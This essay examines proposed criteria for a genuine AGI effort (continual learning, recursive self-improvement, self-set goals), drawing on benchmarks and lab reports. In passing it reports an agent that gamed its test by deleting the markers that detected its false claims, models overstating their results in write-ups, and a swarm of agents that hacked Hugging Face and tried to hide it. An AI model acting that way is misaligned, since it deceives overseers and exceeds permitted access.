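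Sutton wants the agent to do all this while running. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he said that "you have to be able to get more complex" at run time. His reason is what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation. The best approximation is tuned to the part of the world the agent is currently in, and since that part changes, the agent has to keep learning.

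Sutton and Wang, the two best-known advocates of this criterion, do not quite agree on what it requires. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer suggested that chatbots already learn, since they form memories about their users and pick things up within a conversation. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change," so he requires lasting change to the model. Wang's definition doesn't mention weights, and NARS has no neural network whose weights could change.

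### Why developers freeze their models

Most developers of language models train a model and then deploy it. When the model fails in a new situation, people gather more data and retrain it. According to the Indian Express article *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik object that humans handle all of this learning from outside the model, before deployment.

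One reason to keep a model's parameters fixed after training is that the developer can test a single version and serve it to everyone. A model that learned from each user would drift away from the version that passed the tests. Another reason is catastrophic forgetting, a technical obstacle in which new training wipes out old skills.

A model with two weights is enough to show how learning a new job can damage performance on an old one. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and suppose it has learned job A, which is to output 1 when the input is (1, 1), using the weights (0.5, 0.5). Job B is to output 0 when the input is (1, 0), but the model at first outputs 0.5. Training on B corrects each weight in proportion to its input, so only *w*₁ changes, falling to 0. The model now does job B perfectly, but on job A it outputs 0.5 instead of 1. Training on both examples together would have found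 the weights (0, 1), which do both jobs, because the updates would also have corrected the error on A.

A large network has the same problem on a much bigger scale because many skills share the same weights. Researchers described it in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam*, and by 2017 they had several partial remedies. One was replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. Others were to penalise changes to the weights that old tasks rely on, train the changed network to reproduce its earlier outputs, or add new units for new tasks. All of these have drawbacks. Replay, for instance, requires keeping the old data and using compute to train on it again.

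Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually. Artificial networks usually have only something like the neocortex.

Networks that train for a very long time can also lose the ability to learn anything new, a separate problem that Sutton stresses, as The Decoder reports. He and Javed developed their ideas partly through an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a small number of little-used units so that the network can keep learning. Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable" with the same ideas. That is still a prediction for networks as large as today's language models, and resetting little-used units more obviously helps a network learn new things than remember old skills.

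### What agents could do by late 2026

Agents now work unattended for long periods, as in Brockman's 12-hour physics problem. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the software-engineering agent Devin, says Claude Fable 5 is the first model he would trust to leave running overnight. This is a customer story on a vendor's website, so it is not a neutral source, but an engineering firm has good reason to notice when overnight work goes wrong.

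Memory between sessions exists too, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how much agents gain from it. The difficulty is that a strong agent can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice on the same series of problems, once with its history and once starting fresh every time. They then computed

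gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with its history, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25 percent.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names and whose prices vary in format by product. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so an agent that remembers how the database works should improve. Halfway through, the table names change, and the agent has to discard some of what it has learned.

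The best system gained 25.4 percent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest possible memory, a full transcript of everything so far. When the same model had to maintain a notepad instead, it gained 18.2 percent. ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons, cost the most to run and gained only 8.6 percent with GPT-5.4. With the same model, another memory system, Mem0, gained 20.2 percent, about the same as the plain transcript's 20.1 percent. Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

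These results show real learning without any change to the parameters, but also its limits. A transcript works well for a few dozen problems but eventually becomes too long for the model to read. The notepad would scale better but performed worse. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its parameters, so their results don't show whether that would have helped.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to ordinary office work. Its 120 tasks span 89 professional roles, and each has five levels that build on one another. The agents kept their notes and skills from task to task while their parameters stayed frozen. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks, even though it could revise and resubmit failed work after feedback. The score is harder to interpret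 than a gain from experience, because an agent that lacks the ordinary skill to pass the first level never reaches the later ones, where remembered experience would help.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five leading agents on nine families of machine-learning research problems. On average, keeping code, hypotheses and procedures from earlier problems helped the agents find better solutions sooner on a fixed budget. Under stricter comparisons that controlled for candidate solutions and timing, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage. The ability to make good use of past work seems to be separate from having a record of it.

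The leading systems have made the least progress on learning that lastingly changes the model itself. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not affect its weights, as Transformer explains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. However, both benchmarks that reported results that year on a full range of office or technical tasks still tested only learning outside the weights. Whether that counts against Douglas's prediction depends on whether he would accept a good enough external memory as a solution.

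Smaller groups have made changing the model their main goal. Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AGI start-up, and founded Oak Lab in 2026. According to the Indian Express article *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models*, the lab wants algorithms that learn in real time "without storing or replaying data", and eventually an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. In London, David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence plans to build a "superlearner" with no pre-training, its investors Huang and Lin announced in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Neither group has produced comparable results yet.

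The clearest success with lasting change comes from manufacturing. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a study of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn about each new configuration without forgetting earlier ones that were still in production, and it was often infeasible to keep all the old sensor data for retraining. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. These models do what Sutton says chatbots fail to do. Hardly anyone would call predicting maintenance needs an AGI effort, though, so continual learning can't be enough to make a project one.

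### A fixed model with a growing notebook

It is harder to decide whether continual learning is necessary. A hypothetical system has parameters that never change and a notebook of unlimited size. In any new job, such as air traffic control or violin repair, it starts badly, writes down what it learns, and within a few months does the job as well as an experienced professional. It keeps its old skills because it keeps its old notes, and it would be a beginner again without them.

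Most people would call this system an AGI, and it fits Wang and Goertzel's description of a system with the potential to solve any problem given proper experience. Yet a criterion that requires continual learning would implausibly imply that its makers had never been working on AGI, because they left the weights fixed.

This reaction assumes that intelligence is a matter of ability and that how the ability is produced matters little. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition, which Wang discusses and rejects, refers only to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Some of Wang's critics lean toward the same view. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to his paper, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, and *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020) argues for a wider definition.

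Wang might not need to reject the system with the notebook, because he objects to constant ability and this system's ability isn't constant. It also looks rather like NARS, which applies a fixed set of rules to a changing store of beliefs. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he describes intelligence as an ability "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources", gained through experience. The notebook could store that experience.

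When the interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether changing a small number of weights would be enough, he pointed to all the new concepts that a language model had to form during its original training. A fixed model reads its notebook using the concepts it already has. It can write down that a certain violin buzzes in damp weather, but if the job depends on a distinction it can't perceive or represent, more notes may not help. The notebook also grows while the amount the model can read at once does not, so the system has to choose which pages to read, and its skill at choosing is stored in the frozen weights.

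This is a good argument against expecting the notebook to work, and the weak results for notepads in *Continual Learning Bench* give it some support, but it does not prove that the system is impossible. An ordinary computer has a fixed processor and can run any program that fits in its memory, including one that forms new concepts, so in principle a fixed model could write itself programs for whatever its weights lack. Whether it could do so at a useful speed is an empirical question. Patel, interviewing Sutton for the Dwarkesh Podcast, defended another possibility, that language models could serve as the foundation for learning from experience.

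More importantly, Sutton's argument doesn't affect the thought experiment, which stipulates that the system masters any new job. The claim that no such system could exist is a prediction about engineering, and if it turned out to be wrong, the system would still be an AGI.

### A theory of how to succeed

Requiring lasting change to the model therefore selects for people who share a theory about how to reach AGI. The theory may well be right. But a lab that freezes its weights and works hard on memory because it thinks that will lead to general intelligence is making a real AGI effort, even if Sutton is right and its approach is mistaken. By writing "nominally", Voss and Jovanovic confuse being mistaken with being insincere, as though a lab that disagreed with them about the necessary abilities could not be sincere about its goal.

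A weaker version of the criterion is defensible, but it depends on what the lab means by AGI. A lab that hopes to train its system for every occupation in advance need not research learning after release. Whether larger models could make that work is a separate dispute. But if a lab promises a system able to learn any job and has nobody working on how it will learn one it wasn't trained for, the lab is not pursuing its stated goal. The approach could be Oak, NARS, a better notebook, or AERA, an architecture designed to keep improving itself after it leaves the lab.

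Work on memory is only weak evidence of a genuine AGI research effort, because a company that only wants to build a better office assistant also needs it to remember its users. The Alberta Plan is stronger evidence because it commits its researchers to years of work on unmarketable problems, such as training a single linear unit when the correct outputs change over time, and explains how each step is meant to lead to a complete agent. A similar plan for a model with fixed weights and an external memory would be equally good evidence.

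## Self-improvement as a criterion

A system that learns on the job gets better at its work, but its way of learning can stay fixed, as the rules of inference in NARS do. Some people also expect a serious AGI effort to involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI, with little human direction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls it a key indicator of AGI.

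### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

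Good said the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first redesign adds an amount *g* to a machine's ability, and each later redesign adds *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is less than 1, the gains add up to

*g*/(1 − *k*),

and no more. With a first gain of 10 percentage points and *k* = 0.5, the machine ends up 20 points better and stays there. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains have no such ceiling. A machine can therefore improve itself recursively without anything like an explosion.

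Good's argument also puts self-improvement after the hard part, since people have to build a machine that outperforms them before it can take over its own design. Using self-improvement as a test of AGI efforts assumes that it can start much earlier, in systems weaker than their makers, and help them reach general intelligence. Researchers have tried this with a system that rewrites itself while running and with programs that search for better versions of their own code. Companies are now trying it on a much larger scale by giving their models a growing share of the work on the next models.

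### A system that rewrites itself while running

AERA, short for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, comes from a group led by Kristinn Thórisson at Reykjavik University. Eric Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues described it in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). It works roughly as follows:

1. The designers write a small "seed", which contains some top-level goals, a vocabulary for what the system can perceive and do, and a few initial models.
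2. Each model is a small piece of executable code that links two patterns of events. One might link an interviewer pointing at a can and asking a question to the guest talking about the can. Run forward, the model makes a prediction. Run backward from a goal, it produces a subgoal: to get the guest to talk about the can, point at it and ask.
3. A great many of these inferences compete for limited computing time, and a scheduler favours those that seem most urgent and most useful.
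4. When a prediction fails, or something the system wanted happens unexpectedly, the system searches recent events for a pattern that would have predicted the outcome and builds new models from it.
5. The system tracks how often each model is right, relies more on the good ones and discards those that keep failing.
6. It also records its own inferences as events, so it can build models of how its other models behave.

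AERA's models hold its knowledge and make up much of its program, so it rewrites itself when it adds or discards them. The process is recursive because better models lead to better predictions and subgoals, which help AERA find the next models. It is "bounded" because it stays within limits that the designers set. The designers supply the goals, and AERA does not rewrite the engine that runs and schedules the models.

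In one experiment, an AERA agent called S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling. Without being given a grammar, it learned to use about 100 words, along with gestures such as pointing, well enough to take part in an interview itself. That is a lot to learn from a small seed, although the conversation had only one format and a few kinds of object.

AERA is good evidence of an AGI effort, since its designers explained which obstacles to general intelligence each part was meant to remove. But this form of the criterion adds little beyond continual learning, because AERA improves from experience after it leaves the lab, and what it learns happens to take the form of code.

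### A program that searches for better versions of its own code

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change was worth making. Such proofs are infeasible for almost any useful program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and colleagues, kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proofs with tests.

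The program starts with one simple coding agent, built around a language model whose parameters never change. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads records of its own failures, proposes a change and edits its own code. The program then tests the new version on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Because the archive also keeps mediocre agents, an unpromising version can later become the ancestor of a good one.

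After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on a set of problems from SWE-bench, where agents use real bug reports to fix real codebases, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on a second benchmark, Polyglot. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves finer tools for editing files and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. Some changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model.

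The researchers also tried to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have run tools. One agent gamed the test, getting a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims. This kind of search improves whatever the test measures, which may differ from what its designers want.

The search also left the most important component, the underlying model, unchanged. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to solving nearly all of it within two years. Most of that rise came from developers training better models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot do. The system's self-improvement is real but limited, and a company that wanted only the best possible bug-fixer could use the same code.

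### Models that help to build their successors

Most discussion of self-improvement in 2026 is about AI companies using their current models to develop the next ones, but the companies define the term differently. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", a process that has already begun.

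OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in a 2025 livestream that the company expected to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a system capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met the first goal. It defined a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and did the measuring itself. The 2028 system, an "automated AI researcher", is supposed to advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) under human supervision.

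In November OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

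These success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they can change when researchers delegate different tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that this may explain part of the rise. The rates also leave out most of the work of deciding what to research. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

OpenAI's staff also credited people with most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the pre-training researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, attributed every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex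 suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its whole research process AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work the company measured.

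The jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months is striking, but the top level, AL5, is a big step up from the one below. The system would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits two weaknesses: there is no standard method, and AI systems help evaluate work done by AI.

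### From more code to faster progress

A company can automate a lot of work without progressing much faster. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

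Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR examined why eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each result needs a fixed amount of code and other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, the engineer could produce only twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code is for work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Anthropic's own examples support this. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

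The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside estimate of the overall acceleration. After about 11 weeks with internal data and staff, METR's researchers found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup itself.

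Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Taken at face value, though, a factor of 12 and an overall speedup of 1.9 give a *p* of about 0.52 in Amdahl's formula, which means AI would be speeding up only about half of the work that limits progress. Even if AI made that half infinitely fast, the overall speedup would rise only to about 2.1.

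Researchers disagree about how much a given productivity gain increases overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that a fivefold speedup of labour would be enough to double progress, and expresses doubt that staff had reached fourfold.

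METR's estimate deserves more weight than the polls because it measures results. But the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public statements have not erred consistently in one direction. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence. By November, METR thought that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

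### Tests of whether AI can do the research itself

People still direct the work inside the companies, so several groups have tested how well AI performs when it does more of a research project itself. The results range from complete failure to outperforming human experts.

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

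The company also gave a team of agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers that the supervised model closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent after 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

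*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the method.

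In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe a test with no target score. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them within a day because of poor or synthetic data. When automated reviews raised serious problems, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

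### Why the results differ

Feedback is part of the explanation. An agent that is speeding up code learns within minutes whether a change worked and can try hundreds of them. An agent writing a paper has to decide for itself whether a disappointing result is due to a bad idea or bad data. Kirgis and colleagues stress this difference, which explains well the contrast between their results and the 52-fold speedup.

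It does not explain Epoch AI's results, because the agents there could also run experiments and measure the gain. They lacked the right idea. A long series of small improvements can make code very fast but may never produce a new training technique. The comparison was also demanding, because Epoch AI picked a technique that had already succeeded, and most human researchers who set out to invent something that good would fail too. The two people in Anthropic's supervision experiment had worked on the problem for only about a week, so their result was much easier to beat.

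People had also chosen that project's problem and written its scoring rubric in advance, so the agents designed the experiments but always had a score to aim at. The agents in Kirgis's study had to manage everything for six days, including their budget and their willingness to change course, and they managed those two things badly. A model could be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still run a project badly.

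All these results may soon be outdated. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They acknowledge that some members of their team are known for a particular position in the debate, but bias can hardly explain why the agents ignored explicit instructions about how to use their time.

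Another Anthropic experiment shows how much results can depend on the choice of comparison. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a next step. A judging model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The models were useful for catching mistakes but were not yet better researchers than the people they advised.

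The evidence suggests that AI now does much of the execution of AI research and some of the choosing of experiments, while people still supply most of the direction. Researchers disagree about how much that limits progress. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models do well. METR's estimate that progress nearly doubled while people were still directing the work gives this some support. Kirgis and colleagues expect fast progress on checkable problems such as efficiency, but not an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the trend, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out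 in advance.

### A coding tool that builds itself

Suppose a company with no interest in AGI sells an assistant that helps programmers build websites. Its engineers use the assistant to write its next version. Each version is better at the job, so the next one arrives sooner, and after a few years the assistant leads most of the work on its own development.

This company would do well on most of the measures that AI labs publish, but its work would not be an AGI effort. Its agents would write nearly all its code and complete a large share of tasks unaided. It could reach AL4 on Epoch AI's scale for more of its work than Anthropic has. Programmers have relied on a simpler version of the same loop for decades, and that isn't an AGI effort either. Many compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, compile their own next versions.

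The prospect that full self-improvement would produce a fairly general system is no reason to count the website company now, when its aim and its research are both narrow. A system that can design its own successor without help has to form hypotheses, run experiments and judge results, and Anthropic expects those skills to carry over to the rest of science. If they do, anyone who completed the loop would end up with something fairly general, whatever they had wanted, and the company would have to stop short of full self-improvement to keep its system narrow. That prediction is reasonable, at least for successors that need original research, but it concerns what a finished system would be able to do.

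As in the surveys, terminology is a poor guide to which efforts are genuine. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI" after the company's September announcements, and *RSI Is the New AGI* describes companies and engineers taking advantage of the term's sudden prominence. One of them, the Japanese research company Sakana AI, launched an "RSI Lab". Sakana had at least worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine first, but a company with no comparable work could use the same name.

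### A lab that rules self-improvement out

The criterion also excludes some genuine efforts. Suppose a lab wants to build a system that can learn any job a person can do, but thinks self-improving AI would be too hard to control. The lab bars the system from changing its own code or working on its successors, and bars staff from using AI in their research. It publishes a plan for reaching general intelligence and spends ten years on it.

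This lab is obviously trying to build AGI. Its rules may let a competitor get there first, or delay the result until after everyone at the lab has died, but those are reasons to doubt that it will succeed. A regulator that adopted the criterion would also make it easy for labs to avoid regulation, as with the survey rules, except that here they would avoid it by being more careful.

The lab's position is coherent despite Good's argument. If AGI can do any intellectual work, it can do AI research, so anyone who aims at AGI aims at a machine that could improve itself. This is true on some definitions of AGI, but the lab's rules restrict what the system may do, whatever it is able to do. Similarly, a hospital can employ a chemist who knows how to make explosives without having the chemist make any. On OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work,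 the lab could even leave AI research out of the system's abilities and still succeed.

The real companies fall between these two cases. OpenAI is working toward an automated researcher but says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue, and that it does not know how to get all the way there safely. In November it added that its reports on the subject "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If a genuine AGI effort had to aim at the complete loop, either company could disqualify itself by being cautious or by claiming to be cautious.

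OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher is still useful evidence about its aims, because it describes a system that would do research on deep learning in general and sets a date, March 2028, when outsiders can check whether the system exists. Neither reason has much to do with recursive self-improvement. The share of code that a model writes is much weaker evidence, because a company that builds websites could report the same number.

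## Self-set goals as a criterion

AERA rewrites much of its own program, but its designers wrote its top-level goals. People also chose the bug-fixing test on which the Darwin Gödel Machine improved. Some writers expect a general intelligence to set such goals itself. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), for example, places humans and AGI at the top level of its autonomy scale, which is for agents "capable of acting independently on intrinsic motivation". On that view, a lab whose systems only do what people ask is not building AGI, however capable those systems become.

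### Planning, learning and wanting

Self-set goals are goals a system originates itself, as opposed to steps it chooses toward a goal someone gave it. People use the phrase for at least three different abilities. Suppose a research institute asks a system to reduce the damage a fungus does to wheat.

- Planning: the system decides to sequence the fungus before it tests any fungicides. It chose the steps, but the institute chose the goal.
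- Choosing what to learn: the system finds that it is weak at soil chemistry and spends a week practising on soil problems that nobody mentioned.
- Originating a final goal: the system begins to protect the fungus for its own sake, or abandons wheat for music. A final goal is one that a system does not pursue as a means to anything else.

The word "autonomy" obscures these differences. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines it partly as a system's capacity for "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes that definition but adopts another, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without requiring human supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a fully autonomous system as one that performs all tasks without oversight.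 An agent could do this without ever choosing a task. A lab that advertises autonomous agents may therefore mean only that they plan well.

A system that only plans toward goals it was given can still do things people didn't want. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* treats the hack as a case of models bypassing safeguards "while pursuing assigned goals". On that account, the agents chose terrible steps without needing a final goal of their own.

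### How an agent sets itself a goal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people supply the task and the score. Researchers on intrinsic motivation instead reward an agent for something internal, such as encountering something new or getting better at a skill. Some of them build "autotelic" agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", which choose their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) doesn't count agents that follow instructions as autotelic, because they don't set their own goals.

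*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the general procedure. For a simulated robot arm with a block on a table, it might go like this:

1. The agent looks at the table and picks a goal from its "goal space", which here contains every position the block could occupy. It picks a spot 30 cm to the right.
2. It tries to push the block there and stores its movements in memory. The block travels only 18 cm.
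3. It copies the attempt and labels the copy with a different goal, moving the block 18 cm, since that is what happened.
4. It scores both versions. If the reward is 1 for ending within 2 cm of the goal and 0 otherwise, the original earns 0 and the relabelled copy earns 1.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts how the agent acts, so a failure at one goal has taught it something about another.
6. The agent updates its rule for picking goals and starts again.

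A common rule for the last step is to favour goals on which the agent is making progress, which steers it away from goals it has already mastered and goals it can never reach. Suppose its success rate has stayed at 95 percent for short pushes, has risen from 20 to 45 percent for long ones, and has stayed at 0 for pushes that would take the block through a wall. Its progress is 0, 25 and 0 points, so it mostly practises long pushes until its success rate there levels off too.

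*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) describes a "self-curriculum", in which an agent sets itself easier goals and then harder ones until it has mastered every skill it can. The paper favours goals expressed in language because an agent can combine familiar ones into new ones. If it knows how to open a drawer and lift a cup, it can set itself the goal of putting the cup in the drawer. Agents that share an environment may choose incompatible goals, so in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) they exchange messages to coordinate their choices.

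The robot arm practised long pushes without being told to, because its designers had chosen a space of possible goals and a rule that made long pushes worth practising. Some autotelic agents also revise their goal space as they learn, using a procedure that people wrote. These agents choose what to learn, but their overall purpose, to get better at as much as possible, still comes from their designers.

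### Search that never finishes

A robot arm with one block soon runs out of things to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, ask what it would take for a system never to run out. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after studying the first *t* products, and let E stand for the average. Novelty means that there is always a less predictable product further ahead: for any *T* after *t*, some later *T*′ has

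E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Learnability means that studying more of the history always helps, so that for *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Suppose an engineering student has seen a system's first 10 aircraft designs and tries to predict later ones. If her error is 3 for the 20th design and 5 for the 40th, the designs are getting more novel. If her error for the 20th falls to 2 once she has studied 15 designs, they are also learnable. A television showing random noise doesn't meet the definition, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of the noise finds nothing new. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary channels doesn't meet it either, because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next.

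Several systems have met this definition for a limited time. DeepMind's AdA learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and its training favoured the tasks it could learn the most from. Novelty levelled off after about a month. POET evolved simulated terrains together with the agents that had to cross them. Moving agents between terrains let them cross some that they could not learn to cross through direct training. POET will stall once the agents can cross every terrain the simulator can express. Voyager, built on a language model, used an automatic curriculum to choose its next task in Minecraft and saved the skills that worked.

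The hard part is to keep generating tasks that are difficult but still learnable, which researchers call the "problem problem". Hughes and colleagues proposed using language models to judge which tasks are interesting, since the models have learned much of what people find interesting. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of agents belongs to the same tradition.

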